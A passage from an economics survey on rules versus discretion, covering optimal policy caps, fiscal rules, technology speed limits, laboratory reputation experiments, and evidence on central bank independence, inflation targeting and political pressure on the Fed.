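Now suppose the law sets a cap of 0.8. When the need is below 0.6, the actor wants less than 0.8 and overshoots by 0.2 as before. When the need is between 0.6 and 1, the actor chooses exactly 0.8. This is too much for the lower half of those needs and too little for the upper half, but on average it is right. The average loss is

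0.6 × 0.040 + (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3 ≈ 0.029

where the first term covers needs below 0.6 and the second covers the rest. No other cap does better. A cap should equal the average need in the cases where it binds, and 0.8 is halfway between 0.6 and 1.

A minimum would do harm, because it would affect only actors who were already choosing too much and would push them higher. Banning choices in the middle of the range would not help either. Half the actors who wanted a banned level would move up and half would move down, so they would still overshoot by 0.2 on average, and their choices would match the need less closely.

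The more the actor's wishes differ from the public's, the tighter the cap should be:

| Actor wants this much more than the need | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Share of cases below the cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | None | 0.083 |

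With a bias of 0.5, the best cap leaves actors no freedom. The cap is 0.5, which is also the best fixed level, and even an actor who faces no need wants that much. Every actor therefore chooses the cap, so a law prescribing 0.5 would have the same effect.

Athey and colleagues found the same pattern in monetary policy. In their model, the central bank wants what the public wants but is tempted to create surprise inflation. Each year it also learns something the public cannot see, such as how harmful inflation would be. The best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate up to it. The cap is lower when the temptation is stronger. If even a bank with the strongest reason to keep inflation low would want to exceed the best fixed rate, the best arrangement leaves the bank no discretion.

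Athey and colleagues prove that the cap should not depend on the bank's record if the bank's private information follows a sufficiently regular statistical pattern. Economists had expected a more complicated rule, such as one that tightens the cap after each year of high inflation to discourage false alarms. In this model, the benefit of such a punishment doesn't justify the harm. The bank and the public share the same goals, so a punishment that hurts the bank next year hurts the public equally, whereas an employer who docks a worker's pay keeps the money. The best rule does depend on the past in some examples they give without that regularity, and it may also do so if the public later gets a good indication of what the bank knew. If everyone can observe a relevant condition in advance, the cap should move with it.

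The argument also applies to individuals. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study people who expect to be tempted to overspend but also to learn things that will change what they ought to spend. They find that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of saving, which amounts to a cap on spending, and that under further assumptions the cap is enough by itself. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can sometimes include penalties that benefit nobody, such as a fee that destroys part of the saver's money. The case for a plain cap is therefore strong for many patterns of need, but not all.

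### When the cap is hard to enforce

So far we have assumed that the actor cannot break the cap, but governments usually can break theirs. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies how to design a deficit limit when the government can break it. In the model, the government values present spending too highly, and only the government knows how urgent that spending is. Society can deter violations only with penalties that are limited in size and also hurt society, such as the higher interest rates lenders charge after a country breaks its rule.

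The best rule is still a cap, with the largest available penalty for any breach. Halac and Yared show that graduated penalties are a mistake in their model. Every penalty harms the public, so it is better to impose either no penalty or the largest one, which deters the most breaches.

The cap also has to be looser when enforcement is imperfect. In the worked example, an actor who faces a need of 1 wants 1.2, so a cap of 0.8 gives it a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. If the largest possible penalty is 0.09, the actor will break the cap whenever the need is above 0.9. Raising the cap to 0.9 prevents every breach and gives the public an average loss of 0.031. Keeping it at 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.040 once the public's share of the penalties is included, which is no better than full freedom. A legislature can therefore lose the whole benefit of a cap by setting it at the ideal level without the power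 to enforce it.

The public should sometimes tolerate breaches of a limit. If the available penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, a tight limit restrains the government in most years, and the public suffers the harm of a breach only occasionally. A limit loose enough to survive every emergency would restrain the government very little the rest of the time. Halac and Yared point out that the tight limit resembles an escape clause with a penalty attached, and that a breach doesn't by itself prove that the rule has failed. A country should loosen the limit if it expects large needs to become more common, and tighten it when it finds stronger penalties.

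Without an outside enforcer, the penalty for breaking the limit has to come from later governments. In that version of the model, Halac and Yared find that a period of overspending follows each breach. A government keeps to the limit because it knows that if it breaks the limit, its successors will too, much as a central bank protects its reputation.

### Speed limits for technology

A further problem with limits on technology is that the regulator's knowledge changes while the policy is in force. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company, such as an AI developer, that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. People learn about the technology by doing, since wider use reveals its effects, and by waiting, since some effects take time to show at any scale. Learning by doing is risky because the scaling is irreversible,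 but waiting postpones the benefits.

The company in the model is more willing to gamble than society, either because it captures a large part of the gains or because others bear much of the harm. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year to society if it is safe and does 10 a year of harm if it is dangerous, with a 60 per cent chance that it is safe. There are two years, and everyone learns whether it is safe after the first. Deploying at once is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 to society on average, while waiting and deploying only after good news is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A company that receives all the gains but bears half the harm values immediate deployment at 8 and waiting at 6, so it deploys at once.

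A tax of 3 on early deployment would stop this company but not one that bears only a quarter of the harm, since that company values immediate deployment at 10. A ban on deployment in the first year would stop both, and the regulator could lift it if the news is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the general version an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and decides for itself how far to scale. The cap moves as new evidence arrives.

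Their first theorem concerns a regulator who does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Among all the taxes, caps and combinations they consider, the adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and no policy can beat what the regulator would have done itself. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, anything alarming enough to slow it down would also be a good reason for society to want it slower. However, a company that already knows its technology is safe still has to wait.

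Their second theorem is about time inconsistency. They call a policy time-consistent if the regulator can never replace the rest of it with something that works at least as well against every possible company and better against some. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee whatever the company knows or wants. The regulator has no reason to regret the limit later, because it sets each new cap according to what it would choose at that point. Any other policy with the same guarantee has to use the same cap and add taxes or rewards beneath it, and the regulator would eventually do better by changing those. With the adaptive limit, the regulator therefore doesn't have to bind itself in advance, as Kydland and Prescott's government does.

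The model assumes that the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled the technology and impose a cap that the company cannot break. It also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, and that the company wants the same thing but is more willing to take risks. The model includes only one company, so no rival can keep scaling while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to cases where waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, but they leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

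## Laboratory experiments on commitment and discretion

Models of reputation allow many outcomes and don't predict which will occur. Robert Lucas suggested in 1986 that the way to make progress on such questions is to put people in the situation and watch what they do. Several economists have since paid volunteers to play policymaker and public. A researcher can make a promise unbreakable by having the policymaker move first, then compare the results with those of policymakers who can still change their minds. The difference indicates how much reputation and non-binding announcements can achieve without enforcement.

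### A dictator and a peasant

In the simplest of these experiments, reported in *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995) paired participants as peasant and dictator. The peasant has some beans to eat or plant. Planted beans multiply, and the dictator takes a share of the harvest as tax. The dictator sets the tax rate before the peasant decides how much to plant under commitment, and afterwards under discretion. Walters (1991), in *Commitment, Discretion and Reputation in Noncooperative Games*, had described the game as a simple version of the capital-levy problem, in which a government is tempted to tax investments heavily once people have made them.

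Suppose the peasant's beans are worth 50 cents and double in value if planted. A dictator who can commit will set the tax at 50 per cent, or just below, because the peasant then does at least as well by planting the beans as by eating them. Each ends up with about 50 cents. Under discretion, the dictator does best by seizing the whole harvest. A peasant who foresees this plants nothing and keeps 50 cents while the dictator gets nothing, so half of the possible dollar is lost.

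The players behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and commitment significantly raised the two sides' total earnings. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the claim that people bargaining over policy will agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided among them, and found that commitment problems undermine it.

In a 2001 follow-up, the peasant-dictator researchers kept the same pairs together, with a five-in-six chance of another round after each one, so a pairing lasted six rounds on average. In the example above, a dictator who always charged 50 per cent would collect about $3 over six rounds, while one who seized the first harvest would get $1, and nothing more if the peasant never planted again. Reputation raised the players' earnings above those under one-off discretion, but not to the level reached under commitment.

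Reputation worked less well when planting was less profitable, perhaps because the dictator then had less to gain from restraint. If 80 cents' worth of beans grows by only 25 per cent, the harvest is again worth $1, but the peasant will accept a tax of at most 20 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the dictator can then expect $1.20 from keeping to that tax, hardly more than the $1 from seizing the whole harvest at once.

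In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter used a game in which a defender tries to deter a series of possible entrants. Most players built reputations and benefited from doing so, but some did not respond to this incentive as the model predicted.

### Earning trust and sliding back

Alan Blinder and Bennett McCallum had argued that a central bank without any means of commitment can simply choose low inflation. In *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve*, Arifovic and Sargent (2003) tested whether undergraduates would do so. In each of twelve sessions, one student acted as policymaker and set inflation, subject to a random error, while three to five others earned money by forecasting it. The policymaker knew how the economy worked. The forecasters could see what had happened in earlier rounds, but otherwise knew only that the policymaker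 controlled inflation.

The policymaker's loss was the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation. Unemployment was 5 per cent when forecasts were right and fell by one point for each point of surprise inflation. The best inflation rate under a binding promise was zero. Under discretion, inflation would be 5 per cent if everyone foresaw it. After each round there was a 98 per cent chance of another, up to a maximum of 100 rounds.

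In nine of the twelve sessions, inflation started near 5 per cent and the policymaker gradually brought it close to zero, and the forecasts followed. Lowering inflation gradually avoids a large initial loss. If forecasters expect 5 per cent, delivering 5 gives a loss of 50. Delivering zero at once pushes unemployment up to 10 per cent and doubles the loss to 100, but delivering 4 raises the loss only to 52. If forecasters then expect 4 and the policymaker delivers 3, the loss falls to 45, below the original 50.

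But in four of the nine successful sessions, inflation temporarily rose again to near the discretionary rate. The temptation to raise inflation is greatest once people expect zero, because a policymaker who keeps it there has a loss of 25, while one who surprises them with 2.5 per cent has a loss of only 12.5.

These results count against the view that a policymaker who cannot commit will always end up with the full inflation bias. They fit the "just do it" argument better, although policymakers needed time to earn trust and some then abused it. The forecasters were also easy to persuade, since they did not know the policymaker could gain by misleading them. Because every session used discretion, the experiment cannot show how much better a binding promise would have done.

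### Announcements and transparency

In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) ran a much larger experiment that did include binding promises. They recruited 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh for six versions of Barro and Gordon's inflation game, and another 56 in Irvine, California, for a seventh. In the first six, each policymaker faced four forecasters. The instructions described the game as moving water between two containers, so that players would respond to the payoffs and not to their opinions about inflation or unemployment.

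All participants knew the policymaker's goals. The ideal inflation rate was 40 on the experiment's scale, and the theory predicts 80 if the policymaker has discretion and no reputation to protect. In the basic version, forecasters moved first and the policymaker saw their average forecast before acting. A random disturbance also affected inflation, so forecasters could not tell whether a high figure was deliberate. After each round there was a five-in-six chance of another with the same policymaker, and most versions had a new policymaker about every six rounds. Sessions averaged 34 rounds.

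The other versions changed one or two features. In the commitment version, the policymaker set policy before the forecasters made their forecasts. In the announcement version, the policymaker first told forecasters the intended policy, and the instructions stressed that the policymaker could choose a different one. With "policy transparency", forecasters learned after each round exactly what the policymaker had chosen. With "economic transparency", they learned about that round's shock to unemployment before forecasting. In the committee version, three people set policy together.

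The table gives average inflation and the policymaker's earnings as a share of the best outcome the theory allows. The earnings columns compare the first and last 15 rounds, or the first and last 12 in the version that combined announcements with policy transparency.

| Version | Average inflation | Earnings, early rounds (%) | Earnings, late rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 45 | 87 | 92 |
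| Discretion | 75 | 65 | 64 |
| Announcements | 69 | 91 | 73 |
| Policy transparency | 79 | 70 | 61 |
| Announcements and policy transparency | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Economic transparency | 75 | 68 | 65 |
| Committee | 67 | 78 | 84 |

Reputation alone barely raised earnings. Policymakers with discretion earned roughly what the theory predicts with no reputation at all, about 66 per cent, even though they had good reason to protect their reputations. Leaving shocks aside, a policymaker could gain at most about 530 points by surprising a trusting public once, but lost 1,600 in every round in which everyone expected the discretionary rate.

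Duffy and Heinemann estimate that, under discretion, 10 extra points of inflation in one round raised a player's next forecast by only about 2 points. Policymakers who inflated in the laboratory therefore lost much less trust than they would in Barro and Gordon's model of reputation, and those who kept inflation low probably gained little.

With announcements, policymakers' early earnings were slightly higher than under commitment, even though they did not keep inflation low. Forecasters believed the announcements enough to expect less inflation than they got, and these surprises lowered average unemployment to 129, compared with a natural level of 140 and the policymaker's target of 120. Policymakers gained by misleading the forecasters, who were paid for accuracy and so earned less. The gain was temporary, as policymakers inflated more in later rounds and their earnings fell to levels comparable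 with those in the other discretionary versions.

Policy transparency did not lower inflation, even though it should have strengthened the effect of reputation because policymakers could no longer blame bad luck for high inflation. When combined with announcements, it did not make policymakers more honest either. It did make forecasters more sceptical, because they could catch broken promises, and they gave roughly half as much weight to what the policymaker said.

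Telling forecasters about the shock did not help either. They disagreed about how the policymaker would respond, and they earned less than under ordinary discretion, although the theory predicted they would earn more.

Other experiments also suggest that announcements have modest or mixed effects. According to Duffy and Heinemann, Cornand and M'baye (2018) found that announcing an inflation target brought no benefit when inflation was the central bank's only objective, and a modest benefit when output was also an objective. Kryvtsov and Petersen (2013) found that announcements about future interest rates made their model economy less stable.

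### Flexibility and experience

In this experiment, unemployment varied more under discretion than under commitment, even though discretion is supposed to let policymakers cushion shocks. The theory predicted that unemployment would typically vary by about 12 points around its average under discretion and 16 under commitment, but it actually varied by 19 and 17. Policymakers with discretion responded to shocks in the right direction, but less than half as strongly as they should have. Changing forecasts and frequent changes of policymaker added to the swings.

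This surprised Duffy and Heinemann, who took it as strong support for rules, though they cautioned that it may not hold for more experienced policymakers. With committees, unemployment varied by only 15 points. Committees also earned somewhat more than single policymakers with discretion, and one of the eight committees came close to the ideal policy. But committees kept their posts for the whole session, while single policymakers usually lost theirs after a few rounds. The improvement may therefore come as much from longer experience as from group decisions.

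Length of service may also help explain why Arifovic and Sargent's students did so much better. Duffy and Heinemann point to timing: policymakers in the earlier experiment did not see the forecasts before they acted, so they could not deliberately exploit them. This is probably only part of the explanation, because policymakers in most sessions could see past forecasts and guess the next ones well. They also expected to stay in charge for dozens of rounds, which gave them more time to benefit from trust, and the forecasters did not know about the temptation policymakers faced. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

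People may not use a means of commitment even when it works. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) studied people bargaining over how to divide a sum of money. The player who receives an offer can gain by committing in advance to reject a low one. Players took advantage of this, but less than theory predicts.

### From the laboratory to real policy

Duffy and Heinemann expect differences between versions of a game to carry over to real economies better than exact numbers do. The experiments therefore support the claim that binding promises outperform announcements more strongly than they support any estimate of how large the difference is.

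Several features of the laboratory probably make reputation look weaker than it is. Players in the largest experiment earned about $37 on average for two or three hours, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. Most policymakers were inexperienced students who held the post for only a few rounds. Everyone also knew the policymaker's goals, so acting strict could not give policymakers the kind of reputation that Backus and Driffill describe.

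Promises may also carry more moral weight outside the laboratory. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of making a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates, and found that people care about keeping promises for their own sake. In Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, the policymakers only stated an intention about moving water, and they had been told they were free to ignore it. A central banker who makes a public pledge may feel more bound by it.

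In other ways, it is easier for reputation to hold policymakers to their promises in the laboratory than in practice. Each announcement was a single number, and with policy transparency forecasters could compare it with what the policymaker did. Nobody could argue about what the promise had meant, claim that an emergency justified breaking it, or revise it afterwards and say that it still stood. Policymakers still produced high inflation.

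## Central bank independence and inflation targeting across countries

Outside the laboratory, economists have to rely on comparisons between existing countries. If the inflation bias is real and independent central banks are less prone to it, countries with more independent banks should have lower inflation without lower output. Testing this requires a measure of independence, and the result depends on the measure used.

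### Scoring independence

Parkin, in *Central Bank Independence, Inflation Targeting and Macroeconomic Performance*, traces this research to a 1978 study he wrote with Robin Bade. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, devised the scheme that most later indices build on. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 provisions from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent).

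| Part of the law | Weight | Scores 1 | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | Term over eight years, chosen by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal | Term under four years, chosen by one or two ministers, dismissible at will |
| Policy decisions | 0.15 | The bank sets policy and has the final word on its legal objectives | The bank has no say |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability comes first, and the bank prevails in a conflict | Price stability is not among the stated goals |
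| Lending to the government | 0.50 | No lending, or very tight limits | No limits |

Suppose a law gives the central bank governor a seven-year term (0.75), lets the council of ministers appoint the governor (0.25), allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bars the governor from other government posts (1.00). These scores average 0.71, which adds 0.14 to the country's total. For the 1980s, West Germany had the highest total, 0.69, and Poland had the lowest, 0.10. The United States scored 0.48, the United Kingdom 0.27 and Japan 0.18.

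Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, although equal weights gave similar results. Later researchers have had to make their own judgements. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan find that current indices give some central banks strikingly different scores, even though most of the indices are based on the same scheme.

A central bank's legal independence can also be a poor guide to its independence in practice. Argentine law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. No rich country averaged more than one change every five years, while more than half of the developing countries did. Yet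 the two groups' median scores for legal independence were almost identical, at 0.33 and 0.34.

Governor turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a compliant governor may stay for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any rich country in the sample. Politicians can also weaken a central bank's legal independence while leaving its governor in place. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, link populism to this weakening of the law but not to dismissals.

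### The first correlations

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that inflation was higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. According to *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023), a policy note from the European finance forum SUERF, the negative correlation between independence and inflation for 1955 to 1988 was nearly perfect. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment, which is what the theory predicts.

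The larger sample that Cukierman and colleagues used gave a more mixed picture. To stop a few hyperinflations from dominating the results, they measured the share of its value that money loses in a year:

D = inflation / (1 + inflation)

When prices double, for example, D is 0.5. Among rich countries, D was lower by 0.06 for each full point on the legal index. By that estimate, a country with 8 per cent inflation that moved from Japan's score to West Germany's would have inflation of about 4.5 per cent. Japan fits the estimate poorly, because its inflation in the 1980s was as low as West Germany's. Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to a finance ministry that was unusually hostile to inflation.

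In developing countries, scores for legal independence had no detectable relation to inflation, but turnover of central bank governors had a strong one. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that a country that replaced its governor seven times in a decade instead of twice would have about 30 per cent inflation instead of 10. Some of this link exists because governments blame governors for rising prices and replace them. High inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next, and high turnover predicted more inflation, so they concluded that each makes the other worse.

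Their result for rich countries depended almost entirely on the limits on lending to the government. An index made only of those provisions did about as well as the full index, and the provisions on governors, policy decisions and objectives added nothing significant. This fits the theory of inflation bias rather poorly, because Rogoff's conservative central banker corresponds most closely to the provisions on objectives, whereas lending limits protect a central bank from a government that wants money to spend. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that the Fed already cannot finance the US government directly, so evidence about lending limits is of little use to Congress.

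### Does independence cause low inflation?

Public dislike of inflation could explain both an independent central bank and stable prices. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that both come from a financial sector able to defend the central bank when high interest rates make the bank unpopular. Without such defenders, a government under pressure will override the bank or change the law.

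Posen built an index of how effectively the financial sector could oppose inflation. A country gets a point if its banks can also deal in securities or insurance, because the industry then has fewer internal conflicts of interest. It gets up to one more point if the central bank does not supervise banks, because the banks then have fewer reasons to disagree with it. A federal constitution adds another point, on the theory that it gives nationally organised interests more influence over monetary policy. Posen then subtracts the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, since a fragmented legislature gives local interests more say.

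He tested the index on 17 OECD countries, using decade averages from the 1950s to the 1980s. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a legal independence score 0.10 higher and annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. When he included financial opposition and independence in the same equation, independence was no longer significantly related to inflation.

The index only roughly measures political influence. Federalism and party fragmentation could affect inflation for reasons unrelated to banks, and Posen weighted the components equally without evidence that they matter equally. Belgium in the 1980s had the highest index value in his data, yet its central bank law scored only 0.17 for independence. Its inflation was a moderate 5 per cent, so the case fits his claim about inflation better than his claim about where independence comes from.

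Posen also cited several studies whose results are hard to reconcile with the credibility explanation. If people trusted independent banks more, those banks should be able to reduce inflation with less unemployment, because workers would accept smaller wage rises sooner. The studies found instead that disinflation seemed to raise unemployment more where the bank was more independent. One possible reason is that people who are used to stable prices sign longer wage contracts, which adjust slowly when policy changes.

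Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested central bank independence alongside other possible causes of inflation, using average inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. When they considered independence by itself among the 18 richest countries, a score half a point higher on the legal index was associated with inflation about 3.7 percentage points lower. They then added past inflation, political instability, imports, national income, income per person, the exchange-rate system, government debt and the quality of the country's economic statistics, a proxy for the government's ability to collect ordinary taxes. The estimated effect of independence fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Financial opposition to inflation did not explain much either.

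That equation estimates ten numbers from 18 countries, so it could easily miss a real effect. It also controls for each country's inflation from 1948 to 1972. If an independent bank had already kept inflation low in those years, its effect is attributed to the country's history instead. The test therefore shows that the original correlation is fragile, but not that independence has no effect.

Campillo and Miron did find support for time inconsistency elsewhere, in that countries that imported more had lower inflation. Surprise inflation weakens the currency, which hurts more where people buy more from abroad, so policymakers in open economies gain less from it. Countries with heavy debts and weak tax systems had higher inflation, which suggests that some governments print money simply because they need revenue.

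Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies in a meta-regression, which treats each study's estimate as one observation to explain why the estimates differ. They found significant publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. After correcting for it, they still found an effect of independence on inflation, and the choice of index did not explain the disagreements between studies. But most of the studies rest on correlations, so combining them cannot show whether independence caused the low inflation.

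### Following countries through reforms

Comparing the same country before and after it changes its law is better, because this controls for lasting national traits such as federalism or memories of hyperinflation. It requires a long record of dated reforms. *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (Romelli, 2022) provides one, and a 2024 update lists 370 reforms in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023. Romelli's index uses 42 criteria and gives equal weight to six areas, including the bank's finances and its duty to report, so lending limits no longer make up half the score.

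Most reforms have increased central bank independence. A summary by the German research institute IMFS (2026) reports 35 increases and 7 reductions after 2016. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries and emphasizes large differences between regions, with many reductions over the past two decades.

In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque used the dated reforms to estimate how policy changes year by year after a new law. They measured discipline by how much faster the money supply grew than real output. Reforms that strengthened independence slowed this excess growth, though larger reforms took ten years to reach their full effect. The effect was stronger in democracies, in countries with large public debts, and where governments had not reversed earlier reforms. The delay is plausible if people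 wait to see whether a government will respect the new law before they trust it. However, slower money growth is only indirect evidence about inflation, and the paper cites research showing that the link between the two has weakened in recent decades, particularly in rich countries.

Romelli found that governments often passed central bank reforms after high inflation or as a condition of loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway, and an IMF programme usually brings spending cuts and other changes that would lower it further, so a reform passed at such a time can look effective even if it did not affect inflation.

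Even if researchers control for past inflation, a political change may explain both the independence law and the fall in inflation. Voters tired of rising prices may elect a government that passes the law and also tolerates the high interest rates needed to bring inflation down. The law may still matter by keeping the policy in place after voters lose interest, but comparing dates cannot separate that effect from the effect of the change in public opinion.

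The effect of a reform also depends on what else restrains the government. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argued that a new law achieves little where leaders can ignore it or where strong institutions already prevented bad policy. Reform should help most where leaders face some constraints, but too few to prevent bad policy. This would explain why results differ so much between rich and developing countries, and why no single estimate of the effect of independence applies everywhere.

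It may also explain the weak findings for rich countries in recent decades. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) describes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the general quality of a country's institutions predicted how well its central bank performed, while independence and inflation targeting had no significant effect. Econofact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows a similar pattern worldwide from 2000 to 2023, with lower inflation in countries with more effective governments. Competent governments may keep inflation low regardless of central bank law. But nearly every rich country has an independent central bank, so there are few dependent ones to compare and even a large benefit from independence would be hard to detect. In the Middle East, Central Asia and the Caucasus, the link between independence and low inflation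 seems to have strengthened over time, according to the IMF's *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness in the Middle East* (2026).

### Inflation targeting

Independence protects a central bank from government instructions but does not determine what the bank will do. Under inflation targeting, which New Zealand pioneered in 1990, the bank has a public numerical goal for inflation and chooses how to reach it. Most targeting banks also publish forecasts, and some must explain in writing why they missed their target.

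The target gives wage negotiators a number to plan around and a standard for judging the bank afterwards. Interest rates take a year or more to affect prices, so outsiders can judge this month's decision better from the bank's forecast than from this month's inflation. If the bank predicts 3 per cent inflation in two years' time against a target of 2 per cent, outsiders can expect it to raise rates now, and can ask why if it doesn't. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2 per cent target, explaining what happened, what the Bank is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. The Bank can therefore let inflation rise after an oil shock, but it has to defend the decision in public. The embarrassment works like a mild version of the fixed penalty that Flood and Isard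 proposed for breaking a rule.

Inflation fell further in countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s than in countries that did not, but the adopters had also started with higher inflation. High inflation tends to fall back towards the average with or without a target, a pattern known as regression to the mean, so the comparison is misleading. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan showed this in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004), which covered twenty OECD countries, including seven that had adopted targets.

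Suppose inflation normally averages 4 per cent, and half of any departure from that average disappears within ten years. A country at 8 per cent will fall to 6, while a country at 4 per cent will stay there. If the first country adopts a target at the start of the decade, a simple comparison credits the target with a 2-point reduction that would have happened anyway. Ball and Sheridan corrected for this by including the starting level:

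change in inflation = a + b × (1 if the country adopted a target, 0 if not) + c × initial inflation

Here *b* is the effect of the target, and *c* measures the tendency of high inflation to fall. In the example, *c* is −0.5 and *b* is zero. In their data, too, most of the apparent benefit of targeting disappeared once they controlled for initial inflation.

The economist Mark Gertler objected that several countries in the comparison group, including Germany and the United States, had no formal target but had central banks that behaved much like targeting banks. If so, Ball and Sheridan measured only the value of announcing a target, and the value of consistently pursuing low inflation could be much larger.

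Shu Lin and Haichun Ye tried a different correction, matching each targeting country with non-targeting countries that had seemed about as likely to adopt a target. In a 2007 study of seven rich targeting countries, they found no significant effect on inflation or its variability. In 2009 they applied the method to thirteen developing countries and found large reductions in both. The difference is plausible, because a central bank with little credibility has more to gain from a public target. But developing countries often adopted targets together with other reforms, such as a floating currency or tighter budgets, and matching on past conditions cannot separate the target's effect from theirs. Ricardo Brito and Brianne Bystedt (2010) allowed for worldwide trends in a panel of 46 developing countries and found much weaker evidence that targeting helped. They also found lower growth in the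 countries that adopted it.

Inflation targets and central bank independence may partly substitute for each other. Jung and colleagues found that independence reforms had more effect in countries without a formal strategy such as an inflation target.

### Measuring political pressure

Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) studies the United States over time instead of comparing countries. Drechsel used archives to record personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. The number of contacts varied greatly between presidents, although the law governing the Fed changed little during much of that period.

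A president may contact the Fed chair for reasons other than pressure, such as a banking crisis. Drechsel therefore relied on one case in which the motive is well documented, Richard Nixon's campaign for easier money before the 1972 election. He built a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices and output move together, and constrained it so that political pressure explained most of the unexpected surge in contacts in late 1971. This let him estimate what usually follows such pressure.

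He found that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raised the price level by more than 8 per cent without raising output. People also raised their inflation expectations more than they do after an ordinary cut in interest rates, which suggests that they were reacting to the loss of independence as well as to cheaper credit. Barro and Gordon's model predicts a similar outcome when everyone expects policymakers to use their discretion.

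The size of the estimate depends heavily on the Nixon years, when oil prices, price controls and the end of fixed exchange rates also affected inflation. The records count only personal contacts, so they omit pressure a president applies in a speech, through an aide or by choosing the next chair.

Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used analysts' reports to look for political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about one bank in ten reportedly faced pressure, mostly to loosen policy, and inflation tended to be higher where banks were under pressure. Some of these banks had strong legal protection.

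## Central banks under pressure

A central bank might keep its promise under government pressure because of a published formula, a law that protects its officials, or voters who would punish the government for interfering. Most successful central banks have had some of each, so it is hard to tell their effects apart by comparing countries. The most informative cases are those in which one of these protections was missing or failed.

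### The Fed in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, the Fed had legal protection but no numerical goal for inflation. Richard Nixon blamed tight money for his defeat in the 1960 presidential election. As president, he appointed Arthur Burns, an adviser who had warned him of that risk at the time, to chair the Fed. In *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006), Burton Abrams used the White House tapes to show Nixon urging Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election. The Fed cut its main interest rate from about 5.5 per cent in August 1971 to 3.3 per cent the following February. Nixon won re-election, and inflation rose from about 3 per cent in 1972 to 12 per cent by the end of 1974.

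Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, offered a different explanation, that officials misread the economy. His argument relies on the Taylor rule, a formula that John Taylor of Stanford University proposed in 1992 to describe good monetary policy:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

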